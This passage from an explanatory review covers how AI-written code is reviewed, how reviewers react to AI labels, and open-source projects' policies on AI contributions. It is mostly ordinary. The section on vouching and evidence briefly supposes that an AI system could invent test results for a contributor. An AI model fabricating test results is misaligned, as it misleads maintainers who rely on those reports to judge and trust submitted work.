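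Practice has changed since then. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human level of about 14% by early 2026. However, for 40.1% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had run the agent. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Whether AI code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

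At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. So more human review can't explain why the revert share stayed flat, although the automated reviewers may have caught some faults.

When people do comment on AI-written code, they go back and forth slightly more than they do on human code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects. Conversations about human code averaged 1.76 rounds, and those in which a person reviewed AI-written code had 11.8% more, or about one extra round in every five conversations. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved a person reviewing an agent's code.

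An extra round of review doesn't necessarily mean there was another fault in the code. In one of their examples, an agent offered to move some changes into a separate pull request, then explained that it couldn't create one. The reviewer needed several more messages to sort this out.

### Which comparison would isolate the source?

Developers choose which jobs to give to agents, and if they pick small, well-specified ones, AI code will look better than it would on the work people keep for themselves. The mix of jobs does seem to differ between agents and people. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits mentioned bug fixes, about a third higher than the human rate in the same projects.

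A longer change has more places to go wrong, so comparing raw fault counts is unfair to an agent that takes on bigger jobs. But dividing by the number of lines can be too generous to the agent. If an agent writes 500 lines for a job that a person does in 50, and each version contains one fault, the agent's fault rate per line is one tenth of the person's.

The labels that separate human from agent pull requests are unreliable too. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 pull requests from AIDev's human sample, about 16% of it, because bots or AI agents had made them. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab audited 325 pull requests labelled as agent-written and found that people had made all the substantive changes in 6% and some of the substantive changes in another 22%. Both kinds of mislabelling make human and agent pull requests look more alike than they are.

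Reverts are a weak sign of code quality. Somebody has to notice the problem and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it, so a security hole that nobody has found leads to no revert. A company may also remove a sound feature because its plans changed.

A randomised experiment would avoid most of these problems. Researchers would give the same real tasks to people and to agents and put every submission through the same tests. Reviewers who didn't know the source would spend the same time on each submission. Other people, also unaware of the source, would then search the accepted changes for faults over several months. Researchers should count faults per task and not adjust for length, because writing ten times as much code for the same task is one effect of the source.

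The closest study may be a controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, which He and colleagues cite. It did not find that code written with AI help was harder to maintain for developers who took it over from others. But it studied people using AI assistants, not agents working alone.

To decide how much to check, a maintainer needs to know only whether AI authorship predicts faults among changes that otherwise look alike, not whether it causes them. A project could take accepted AI and human changes of similar size and purpose, have reviewers spend another hour on each, and compare the faults they find. If they find more in the AI changes, it makes sense to spend more time reviewing AI changes.

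Other visible signs may predict whether code will need a fix better than its source does. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that an agent pull request with ten times as many commits as another in the same repository had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix. They tested this only on agents' work, but a maintainer can count the commits in human pull requests too.

### Do the faults call for different checks?

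AI and human code have different faults when first written, but the differences are harder to see during review and after merging. When people reviewed AI agents' code, 54% of the defects they raised were functional, compared with 43% for human code, and 9% were logical, compared with 16%. Zhong, Noei and colleagues describe these differences as small. After merging, the share of modifications that fix bugs is about the same for both, though "bug fix" is too broad a category to show whether the bugs are alike.

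The more distinctive problem may be code that looks right but comes without a reason for being written that way. Suppose an agent makes a program retry a payment whenever the bank's server doesn't answer. The code runs and seems sensible, but if the first payment went through, the bank may charge the customer twice. A reviewer would want to ask whether the agent had considered this. Yet such questions made up only 17% of reviewers' opening comments on agents' code, compared with 31% on human code. Perhaps agents explain their code better, but reviewers may also see little point in asking them.

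*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a change arrives without a rationale, evidence of testing or an owner. The paper distinguishes this from correctness, since a correct change can still be hard to review. For example, a reviewer may spend another hour reading code without learning why it retries a payment. Requiring the person who submitted the code to explain what happens when the first payment succeeds would be quicker.

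Tests can also repeat a mistake in the code. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, and an agent writes code that applies the offer only above £50. If the agent then bases its tests on that code, one of them may confirm that an order of exactly £50 pays for delivery. That test would pass, as would any others that repeat the mistake. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's warning about fitting a specification to a program applies here. A test of a £50 order would catch the mistake if someone wrote it from the shop's request without looking at the code.

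None of these studies counted how often agents' tests go wrong in this way, so the argument for independent tests is based on how the mistake arises and how easy it is to catch. People who write their tests after their code can make the same mistake. Independent tests are most useful when the same author wrote both the code and its tests, as agents often do in a single run.

For some faults, checking only AI-written code would be a mistake. On Kraishan's figures, a maintainer who scanned only AI pull requests for passwords and keys would skip the human ones, which contained them more than twice as often.

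## Do reviewers judge the same work differently when it is labelled as AI-made?

Reviewers may reject AI-written pull requests because they distrust AI or because the code is worse. Records from real projects can't easily separate these explanations, since the AI changes and the human changes are different code. Researchers can separate them in an experiment by showing the same work to different reviewers and telling some that an AI system made it and others that a person did. If the researchers assign the labels at random, any difference in the reviewers' judgments too large to be chance must come from the label.

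An AI label can change what reviewers think of the author, what they think of the work, and how many real faults they find. Most experiments have measured opinions of the author or the work, which matter a lot to the people under review but don't show whether suspicion makes accepted work safer.

Suppose a fifth of the changes sent to a project are faulty, and a reviewer accepts 30% of the faulty ones and 90% of the sound ones. About 8% of the accepted changes are then faulty. If the reviewer is told that an AI system wrote the code and becomes stricter about everything, accepting 20% of the faulty changes and 60% of the sound ones, about 8% of the accepted changes are still faulty, and the project accepts a third fewer sound changes. If the label instead makes the reviewer search harder for faults, so that only 10% of the faulty changes are accepted and still 90% of the sound ones, less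 than 3% of the accepted changes are faulty. To distinguish these two reactions, an experiment has to include both faulty and sound work and record how often reviewers accept each.

### Opinions of the author

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran the largest set of experiments, 13 in total, covering many kinds of work and more than 5,000 participants. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that trust fell in every experiment when somebody disclosed using AI. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Gentler wording, such as saying that AI had only proofread the work, did not prevent the drop.

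*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* examines why disclosing AI use lowers trust. Participants read a short invented scenario, and disclosure made the use of AI seem atypical, uncommitted and inauthentic, which lowered their trust. People can have these impressions without believing that the work contains mistakes. For example, a client could think less of a designer for using AI and still be happy with the logo.

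A similar penalty appeared among programmers. *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 1,026 engineers evaluated the same Python code. Those who believed that the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower. Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025) reports this as a fall from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale. The drop was 0.83 points for female authors, which implies a drop of about half that for male authors. Engineers also rated female authors lower than male authors overall (6.21 against 6.77), a gap almost as large as the overall penalty for using AI.

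*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average penalty came from engineers who had not adopted AI themselves. They marked AI users down by 0.46 standard deviations, while engineers who had adopted it marked them down by only 0.02.

### Opinions of the code

The earliest of these experiments on code predates today's AI agents. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020), in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, showed 37 students 60 real pull requests while scanning their brains. A third of the pull requests came with a man's photograph, a third with a woman's, and a third with a computer avatar that stood for an automatic repair tool. A second version used the same code with different labels. The students had 25 seconds to accept or reject each change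 and didn't know the experiment was about authorship.

Reviewers accepted 78.0% of the changes labelled as machine-made, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 84.4% of those labelled as a woman's. Huang and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to accept a machine's code. But the gap between the machine and male labels is under two percentage points and, with about 570 decisions per label, could easily be due to chance. Their statistical test compared all three labels at once, and its positive result seems to come more from the high acceptance of changes labelled as a woman's than from any dislike of machines.

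Butler and colleagues ran a larger, more recent test in October and November 2025. In it, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. The researchers randomly varied whether the supposed author was a Level 1 (junior) or Principal (senior) engineer, and whether a sentence in the description of the change said that AI had helped generate the code or that the author had used no AI.

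The AI label made no detectable difference to any rating. Its estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.06. The penalty that Acar and colleagues found would be about −0.28 on this scale, well outside that range.

The job title did affect the ratings. Engineers rated a junior author 0.18 standard deviations less competent than a senior one, and rated the junior author's code 0.15 lower. They also found the same code less readable and less secure under the junior title. Senior reviewers showed about as much bias as junior ones.

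This finding is a problem for the argument that checking by source is justified because reviewers already do it sensibly with each other. An author's title probably carries some information about how good their code is on average, but it should matter less once reviewers can read the code. These reviewers had the code in front of them, and the title still changed how readable they thought it was.

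The experiment provides less evidence about safety. Neither label changed the number of comments reviewers left, but Butler and colleagues did not count how many of the planted bugs the reviewers found. A comment about a variable's name would count the same as one about a crash.

### Do reviewers who know the source find more faults?

Two experiments come closer to answering this, but they suggest different answers. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), 385 participants reviewed a set of code changes and had to accept or reject the one suggested correction it included. The researchers varied whether the suggestion was right, whether the code was simple or complex, and whether the label credited a person or an AI system. They could therefore separate accepting a wrong suggestion from rejecting a right one.

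The label had no statistically supported effect on either mistake, but complex code did lead people to accept wrong suggestions more often. Although the experiment can't rule out a small effect of the label, it gives a project more reason to spend extra time reviewing complicated changes than AI-labelled ones.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, found that the label helped. They gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java projects containing code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool. The researchers had worded their prompts so that Copilot would make particular kinds of mistake. For example, a constructor for lions in a zoo program set the colour of the lion's feathers. Only half of the participants knew that Copilot had written the code.

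The informed group was better at finding and repairing the faults. They also searched more, used Copilot more and reported a heavier mental workload. Most of the uninformed group apparently never guessed where the code came from, so their own ability to recognise AI code did not make up for not being told.

The results may differ because the tasks differed. Singh and colleagues asked for a decision about one suggestion. Tang and colleagues asked people to repair the code and gave them up to 20 minutes per project, so anyone who became suspicious had time and a reason to investigate. It seems plausible that a label helps when it makes reviewers search more, but does little when it only influences a quick judgement.

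But every section of code that participants had to repair in Tang and colleagues' experiment was faulty, so extra suspicion could only help, and the experiment could not show how much effort people would have wasted on sound code. It also compared an AI label only with no label. Telling people that the code probably contained mistakes, without mentioning Copilot, might have worked just as well. If so, a defender of source-neutral rules could say that reviewers should be told this about all code. A third group given that warning would have tested the idea, but 28 people are too few to divide much further.

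*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats this experiment as strong evidence for labelling AI code, but notes the added workload and doubts that the benefit would last in a project where nearly every change carries the label. The company that He and colleagues studied has already reached that point. A reviewer there who searches harder whenever the label appears has to do so for nearly every change, and most people can't keep that up.

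### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers report a much stronger reaction to AI than most of these experiments measured. In a survey by Rahman and colleagues, most practitioners said they require more evidence for AI-authored pull requests. When asked how much they initially trust the code to be correct, 64.9% said they trust AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, and only 10.9% said they trust them more.

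The reviewers also gave different reasons for approving human and AI work. For human work, the most common reason was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%, against 23.8% for AI work). For AI work, it was that the reviewer had personally reasoned through the critical cases (55.2%, against 28.5% for human work). When the reviewers ranked eight review activities by the time each takes, running the code themselves ranked about one place higher for AI work than for human work, and understanding the author's intention from the description ranked about one place lower.

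In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues asked how willing reviewers would be to accept, without further explanation, a revision that had already passed its automatic tests. For refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), 146 respondents were less willing when AI had generated the revision and 21 were more willing. The gap was smaller for revisions that added tests, with 81 less willing and 39 more willing.

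One reason so many people say this, even though 447 engineers at Microsoft showed no sign of it, is that the survey asked about a different thing. Respondents had in mind the AI pull requests they usually see, which may be larger, fit the project less well or come from someone who can't explain them. Of the 158 who said that AI work is harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing project context and 29.7% mentioned problems of ownership or communication. A label experiment deliberately removes these differences. A reviewer could therefore have no prejudice against the label and still truthfully report asking for more evidence.

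The survey's design probably widened the gap too, by encouraging respondents to think of differences. Each question about human work appeared first, with the matching question about AI work on the same page, and respondents knew that the survey was comparing the two. Rahman and colleagues treat the gaps in willingness to accept revisions as upper limits on the effect of authorship alone, because the AI version of the question also mentioned an additional human explanation.

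People's accounts of what influences their reviews are also unreliable. Huang and colleagues' students were about three times as likely to admit a bias against machines as one about gender, yet their acceptance rates differed more between male and female authors than between male authors and machines. Butler and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which every participant looked at the author's picture on a pull request, but only 2% said they had.

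Rahman and colleagues' figures are therefore best read as a record of the standards reviewers think they should apply, and they don't show how far reviewers apply them. Duma and colleagues found that, in repositories with both human and agent pull requests, people took part in reviewing each kind about equally often, which is evidence against a strong general habit of extra checking for agent work.

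### Why some experiments find a penalty and others don't

Butler and colleagues favour familiarity with AI as the explanation. Almost all of their participants (97.8%) used AI to generate code, and 81% used it to review code. In Acar and colleagues' experiment, only 41% of the engineers had adopted AI, and those who had adopted it imposed almost no penalty. If this explanation is right, the penalty should fade as more people use the tools.

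Other evidence makes this less certain. Reimann says trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often. Butler and colleagues, summarising the same research, add that the penalty was smaller among people who viewed technology favourably, but did not disappear. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 78.2% of respondents had reviewed at least ten AI pull requests, and those who had reviewed more showed only a slightly smaller trust gap, at the edge of statistical significance. Also, nobody randomly assigned these people to use or avoid AI. Engineers who look down on AI-assisted colleagues may avoid the tools for the same reason, so making them use AI wouldn't necessarily change their minds.

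Perhaps reviewers object to AI working alone but not to a person using it. Huang and colleagues' label described an automatic tool with no human author, and Rahman and colleagues asked about pull requests generated mainly by AI. At Microsoft, the label named a person who had used AI for help, so somebody was answerable for the code. This explanation fits the code review results fairly well, except for Acar and colleagues' experiment, in which using AI was enough for a penalty. Schilke and Reimann's work also points against it. They argue that people trust an AI system working alone more than a person who admits using AI for the same task, because in the person's case it is unclear whether the person or the AI did the work. An experiment could test the explanation by crediting the same code to a person, a person with an AI assistant, or an AI agent working alone.

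Many of the Microsoft engineers may not have noticed the AI label. It was one unhighlighted sentence in a short description, while the author's job title appeared beside a name and photograph at the top of the page. This difference alone might explain why the title had an effect and the AI label didn't.

Butler and colleagues searched the optional written feedback for mentions of AI, but did not ask participants afterwards whether the author had used it. Participants mentioned AI in 28 of 238 responses to AI-labelled code and 7 of 236 responses to the rest. So some people noticed the label, but we can't tell how many from these counts. Suppose those who noticed applied the full penalty of 0.28 and everyone else applied none. If 40% noticed, the average effect would be about 0.11, which is inside the confidence interval. If 60% noticed, it would be about 0.17, which is outside it. The experiment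 is therefore evidence against a penalty of that size only if roughly half of the participants or more noticed the label.

That seems fairly likely for experienced reviewers reading a short description, and the engineers in Acar and colleagues' experiment who used AI also showed no penalty. Familiarity probably explains much of the difference in how people rate AI users' competence. It is much less clear that familiarity would remove reviewers' doubts about a large change from an unsupervised agent, because neither experiment tested such a change.

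### Trusting the machine too much

Reviewers who treat AI and human code equally are making a mistake if the AI code is riskier than human code that looks the same, just as they would be if they marked down sound work for being AI-made. Evidence on accepted code suggests that any difference in risk is modest. Automation researchers have long worried that people make both errors, rejecting good output because a machine produced it and accepting bad output for the same reason.

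Some of the evidence on programmers shows the second error. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. They were writing code rather than reviewing someone else's, but a developer who runs an agent and approves the result is in a similar position. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work by Ryan and colleagues, who found that inexperienced programmers trusted automatic repairs more than human ones.

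Reviewers may also come to trust agent work more as they review more of it. Agarwal and colleagues found that by early 2026 people were leaving fewer merged agent pull requests without any human review, but they contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more agent work and commented less over time. Both findings could be true if more pull requests get human review but each review is less thorough. The number of reviewed pull requests would then rise even though the quality of review had fallen.

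Familiarity may therefore remove an unfair prejudice, or it may make people careless. A rating scale can't separate these effects, and the Microsoft engineers' even-handed ratings are compatible with either. To find out which occurs, researchers would need to plant faults in both AI-labelled and human-labelled work and follow the same reviewers for months, since a habit of approving work without checking it carefully would hardly show in a 30-minute session.

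If a maintainer only asks reviewers to "be more careful with AI code", the result depends on each reviewer's suspicion, which varies with their own use of AI and may wear off. A required check, such as running the code on a new test, works the same way however the reviewer feels about AI.

### What would hiding the source gain and lose?

Academic journals and conferences have experimented with hiding authors' names for much longer. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) studied a computer science conference where each paper went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. The reviewers who saw names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors and by people at leading universities and companies. Huber and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers the same finance paper, by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher. About 65% of reviewers recommended rejection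 when the paper showed only the little-known researcher's name, about 48% when it showed no name, and about 23% when it showed only the laureate's name.

No label in the code experiments changed verdicts nearly that much, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The anonymous version in Huber and colleagues' design is useful because it shows that a name can both help and hurt. Compared with that version, the laureate's name reduced rejections by more than the unknown name increased them. If the same happens in code review, lenient review of a respected colleague's work may be a bigger risk to projects than harsh review of work labelled as AI-made.

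Hiding the author would reduce such effects in software too. Butler and colleagues cite research by Terrell and colleagues, in which GitHub maintainers accepted women's pull requests more often than men's when the author's gender was not visible, and less often when it was. At Google, senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of strong pushback than junior ones, even after researchers allowed for differences between the code changes. Butler and colleagues compared this gap with the results of their own experiment and estimated, very roughly, that bias in reviewing identical code could explain a third of it. The rest may reflect real differences in the work, which reviewers would still see without the names.

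Reviewers would also lose useful information. They couldn't adjust for a source's record of faults, and they might miss the prompt to search that seems to have helped the informed group in Tang and colleagues' study. They wouldn't know whom to ask about a puzzling decision. In a small project they could often guess the author anyway, and an agent's habits or an unusually long description might identify it.

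A project can show reviewers some facts about where a change came from and hide others. Knowing that an agent wrote both the code and its tests helps a reviewer decide what to check, while the submitter's job grade mostly affects what the reviewer expects to find. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* separates the record of how a change was made from the question of who is responsible for it, and notes that one label on a whole pull request can't show which parts an agent generated and which parts a person later repaired. A review tool could show that history for each part of the change and leave out the submitter's photograph and job title.

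The point at which reviewers learn the source could also matter. A reviewer might read the code and write down any faults before learning who or what made it, then use the source to decide where to look again. That way, the label would not influence the first reading. Because this requires a second reading, a project would probably want to keep it for changes where a missed fault would do serious damage.

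## What rules do software projects set for AI-written contributions?

Many software projects now have rules that determine whether a reviewer opens the code at all, a step that comes before the point where the label experiments start. Most of these rules are recent. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* tracked 92 files that projects had written solely to set out an AI policy. Eight dated from 2025 and 84 from 2026. Maintainers had already revised about half of the 92 files.

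### What the rules say

Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, has one of the plainest bans. In April 2024 its council voted unanimously to make it "expressly forbidden" to contribute anything created with the help of AI language tools, as Michał Górny announced on the project's mailing list. The council can revisit the ban if somebody makes a case for a tool without copyright, ethical or quality problems. According to heise's *Gentoo Linux bans AI code*, Górny accepted that language models can help people who know what they are doing, but doubted that every contributor does.

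Other bans are mainly about copyright. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) quotes the rules of QEMU, a program that imitates computer hardware, and NetBSD, an operating system. QEMU declines AI-generated contributions because the law on who owns them is unsettled. NetBSD presumes that such code is "tainted" and requires written approval before anyone adds it. Better testing would not answer this objection, because a program can pass every test and still contain code that belongs to someone else.

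LLVM, a widely used toolkit for building compilers, lets contributors use any tool but requires a human in the loop. Contributors must read and review everything a language model produces before asking anyone else to look at it, and they must be able to answer questions about it. Under the policy, "the contributor is always the author" and is fully accountable. Contributors should also label work that contains a substantial amount of generated content, to help reviewers rather than to track which parts of the program AI wrote. Agents may not act in the project's spaces without a person's approval.

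Ghostty, a terminal program, has stricter rules, which Hora and Robbes (2026) reproduce in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*. Under these rules, contributors must name any AI tool they used and say how much of the work it did, and people who can't explain their changes without AI help should not contribute.

Some projects say they hold AI-written contributions to the same standards as any others. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, apply the same licensing and quality requirements "independent if AI is used or not", in a passage that Yang and colleagues quote. But they have specific rules about AI for security reports, which they investigate before other work. They advise people against pasting in an AI-generated report, and they immediately ban anyone who sends a made-up one.

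A project can also limit who may contribute. The maintainers of tldraw, a drawing tool, automatically close every pull request from outsiders, and they call this a temporary policy until GitHub offers better ways to manage contributions. PocketBase, a database program, accepts pull requests only from existing collaborators because of what its maintainers call "LLM spam". Outsiders can still propose a fix to PocketBase by opening an issue that links to their own copy of the code. Both projects' rules also apply to code written by hand.

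### How common are these rules?

The surveys of policies don't support the claim that most open-source projects have banned AI contributions, although Posch (2026) writes in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that most have "firmly banished or heavily curtailed" them.

Hora and Robbes searched the contribution guidelines of 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found 118 AI policies. With Zacchiroli, they later searched 2,000 projects, added 36 well-known projects and organisations, and collected 281 policies, which they classified by hand. Two of the researchers separately classified a sample of 30 policies and agreed on 90% of the classifications.

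| What the policy does | Hora and Robbes (118 policies) | Hora and colleagues (281 policies) |
|---|---|---|
| Allows AI-assisted code | 78% | 83.3% |
| Discourages it (first survey) or forbids it (second) | 22% | 14.9% |
| Requires disclosure | 51% | 48.8% |
| Requires a person to review or understand the work | 74% | 67.3% |

Hora and colleagues take the rise from 78% to 83.3% as a sign that projects are not becoming more restrictive. The rise is weak evidence of this, because the second survey covered more projects and used different categories. The first survey counted Mastodon, a social network, among the projects that discourage AI. Under its policy, Mastodon does not generally encourage AI-assisted work but does not forbid it.

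Posch's claim is easier to defend if "curtailed" includes requiring that somebody understand the code. But most popular projects have no policy, or none that the surveys found. Only 245 of the 2,000 projects had one. In the rest, contributors depend on the individual maintainer's opinion.

Yang and colleagues studied the reasoning behind the rules. They screened the 800 most-starred projects on GitHub, found 37 with explicit AI rules, and followed links from those to 30 more. Of the 67 projects, 40 mainly set special conditions for AI work, 14 mainly prohibited it, and 13 mainly relied on their ordinary quality standards. These figures don't show how common each approach is among all projects, because projects that cite each other's policies may take similar approaches. The two people who classified the projects disagreed most often about whether a project mainly set special conditions or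 mainly relied on its ordinary standards.

Of the 281 policies, 78 forbid AI in conversation and 42 forbid it in code. DuckDB, a database project, may hide comments that its maintainers believe an AI system wrote. It makes some sense to restrict conversation more often than code, because maintainers can test code regardless of who wrote it, but they ask questions in a review to find out what the contributor was thinking, and they may not learn that from a generated answer. These rules make contributing harder for some people, including those who write in a second language, and some projects, such as LLVM, explicitly allow AI for translation.

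### Why maintainers refuse work they haven't read

The effort of writing a change used to filter submissions. Someone who spent a weekend fixing a bug had usually run into it, cared about it and learned something about the program. An AI agent can now produce a similar-looking fix in minutes, while a reviewer may still need an hour to read it. The maintainers of FastAPI, a tool for building web services, compare low-effort AI submissions to a denial-of-service attack, which overwhelms a website with requests.

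LLVM's policy has a "golden rule" that a contribution must be worth more to the project than the time spent reviewing it. The policy calls a contribution "extractive", a term from Nadia Eghbal's book *Working in Public*, if reviewing and merging it takes more effort than the benefit to the project's maintainers justifies.

We can write this as a simple inequality. Take some group of submissions, such as AI-written pull requests from strangers. Let $p$ be the share that reviewers would end up merging, $v$ the value of a merged one in hours of maintainers' time, and $c$ the hours needed to review any one of them. Reviewing the group is worthwhile on average if

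$$p\,v > c$$

Suppose a merged change is worth three hours of maintainers' time and a review takes one. If 60% of submissions are worth merging, each review gains the project an average of 0.8 hours. If AI makes submissions easier to generate and the share falls to 25%, each review loses an average of 0.25 hours. The maintainers would then do better to close all of these pull requests unread, even though one in four is worth merging.

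This argument doesn't depend on AI code being faulty more often, for which there is only weak evidence. The share worth merging can fall because people send correct changes that nobody wants. The maintainers of Docusaurus, a tool for building documentation websites, complain of thousand-line AI pull requests that add features no one asked for. Reviewing can also take more work because the changes are so large. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which a member of the steering committee for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, submitted 19,000 lines he had generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions.

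A long review queue, though, justifies turning away AI work only if reviewing it is less worthwhile than reviewing other work. If a project receives 30 pull requests a week, has time to review ten, and finds the AI ones just as worthwhile as the others, choosing ten at random would work as well as excluding the AI ones.

LLVM's policy gives one reason why the source of a contribution might matter even when the code is perfect. Before language models, maintainers would often review any change from a newcomer, partly because the person might stay and become a colleague. If the newcomer just passes each comment to a language model, nobody learns anything and the project gets only the code. The same lines can therefore be worth less to LLVM when an agent wrote them. LLVM forbids using AI on issues labelled "good first issue" for the same reason, and the Matplotlib maintainers likewise kept a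 task for beginners.

Another reason may be that a stranger's generated pull request saves very little work if the maintainer could get much the same fix by giving the same model a one-line request. It may even add work, because the maintainer doesn't know what the stranger asked for.

A maintainer who thinks a pull request breaks LLVM's policy can send the policy's standard reply instead of rejecting it. The reply asks the contributor to justify the reviewers' time, which they can do by making the change smaller, simpler or more useful to the project. If that fails, maintainers can label the pull request "extractive" to warn other reviewers, and eventually ask moderators to lock the conversation. One of the policy's examples of good practice is a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool for checking that an optimisation doesn't alter what a program does. A strong check makes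 a change easier to review, so the change can be worth a maintainer's time whoever or whatever wrote it.

The policy states that nobody can objectively weigh a contribution's burden against its usefulness, and it leaves the decision to the maintainers. That is probably unavoidable, but it makes decisions very open to the kind of bias that made Microsoft's engineers rate the same code lower when it appeared under a junior job title.

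### Should the tool matter?

Contributors who use AI carefully may understand every line they submit, so they can reasonably complain that a rule about AI groups them with people who submit code they don't understand at all.

Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), has taken their side. Earlier in 2026, the kernel's developers began asking contributors to mark AI-assisted changes with an "Assisted-by" tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that in October the developer Sasha Levin proposed dropping the tag, largely because so many people left it out. When another developer argued that the project still needed clear expectations about AI, Torvalds replied that it would not make "stupid rules" about which tools people can use. In his view, what matters is whether developers understand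 what they are doing. He suggested sarcastically that the project might as well ban compilers, so that everyone had to write in assembly language to prove they understood their programs.

The comparison with compilers omits a difference in what reviewers read. Reviewers read the code a person wrote and rarely check the compiler's output, because compilers seldom make mistakes. When an agent writes the code, reviewers have to read the agent's output, and they rarely see the instructions that produced it.

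His main point is stronger. A maintainer who knows that a contributor understands a change learns little more from hearing which tool they used. But maintainers can't tell whether a stranger understands a change, and anyone can claim to. Some projects therefore ask for evidence that takes effort to produce. Kornia, a computer-vision library, requires contributors to paste in the results of tests they ran on their own machines. This helps only if contributors don't invent the results, which an AI system could also do for them.

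The Linux kernel's rules are less neutral than Torvalds's remarks suggest. In September its *AI Coding Assistants* page still included a request for the tag, which was gone by 5 November. But the proposal did not change a second document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*. Under those guidelines, people who generate a contribution automatically should expect extra scrutiny "in proportion to how much of it was generated". Individual maintainers may treat such work like any other, ask for more testing, review it after human-written work or reject it.

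Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made, according to a report by the news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). They agreed that this information belongs in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, and not in the program's permanent history. That seems the right place if the information is only for reviewers. *Corporate Linux* objects that if the kernel gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether AI code was responsible. Researchers who want to compare fault rates would have the same problem.

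Projects can also respond to easily produced code by reducing the work of reviewing it. Posch reports that the kernel's developers have introduced a review bot called Sashiko and secured a budget for using Meta's language models. They run several models on each patch to weed out false findings. If this saves reviewers enough time, many submissions that were not worth reading would become worth reading. LLVM's policy, by contrast, bans review tools that post comments without a person checking them first. An AI reviewer can reduce the hours spent on a newcomer's patch, but it doesn't help the newcomer become a maintainer.

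### Vouching for contributors

Vouch, a tool by the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, filters people before anyone reviews their work. A project can use it to require that newcomers get an endorsement before taking part in certain ways. Projects can also rely on each other's endorsements, an arrangement Yang and colleagues call a web of trust. The Ghostty project keeps a public list of people who have sent it obviously bad AI work. It blocks them from contributing again and invites other projects to consult the list.

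An endorsement restores some of the old filter, because a newcomer has to impress someone enough to get one. Nobody has to work out whether AI wrote the code, because the source that matters under this rule is the person submitting it. A trusted contributor can use an agent for everything, while a stranger has to wait for an endorsement even if they wrote their fix by hand.

This wouldn't have helped with the 19,000 lines at Node.js, because their author was already one of the project's leaders. It may also require trust too early. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues found that reviewers judging a newcomer's AI-written pull request cared more about how the person took part in the current review than about reputation alone. A newcomer who can't open a pull request can't show how they take part in a review, unless the project lets people make themselves known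 first by reporting bugs or discussing a design.

Sharing lists between projects saves time but also spreads mistakes. If one maintainer wrongly decides that a contributor's clumsy first attempt was careless AI work, a list that 50 projects consult could shut that contributor out of all of them. A project that uses a shared list should at least let people appeal.

Public lists of denounced people are still rare. Of the 188 measures against low-quality AI work that Hora and colleagues counted in their 281 policies, only three publicly denounced people. Closing pull requests with little or no review accounted for 91, banning users for 39, refusing autonomous agents for 26, and restricting new or outside contributors for nine.

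Curl's maintainers stopped paying rewards for security reports because the money encouraged people to invent problems. This policy doesn't require them to judge people or tools. It may put off some honest researchers, but it removes a reason to send false reports, whether people write them by hand or with AI.

### Do the rules work?

Hardly anyone has measured whether these rules work. Yang and colleagues read policies but did not test them, and they list how often contributors comply with disclosure rules as a question for future research. Hora and colleagues say it is unclear whether banning users or restricting newcomers is good for a project in the long run.

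The most direct evidence is on disclosure. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Chen and colleagues in which projects that adopted an explicit AI policy had more disclosure of AI use and richer discussion in reviews. This association doesn't show that the policies caused the difference, because projects may write a policy when AI work is already arriving and people are already talking about it. A written requirement can also achieve little. Linux kernel developers counted 18,533 changes for Linux 7.3 and found that only about 10% carried the required tag, though they believed that far more had involved AI.

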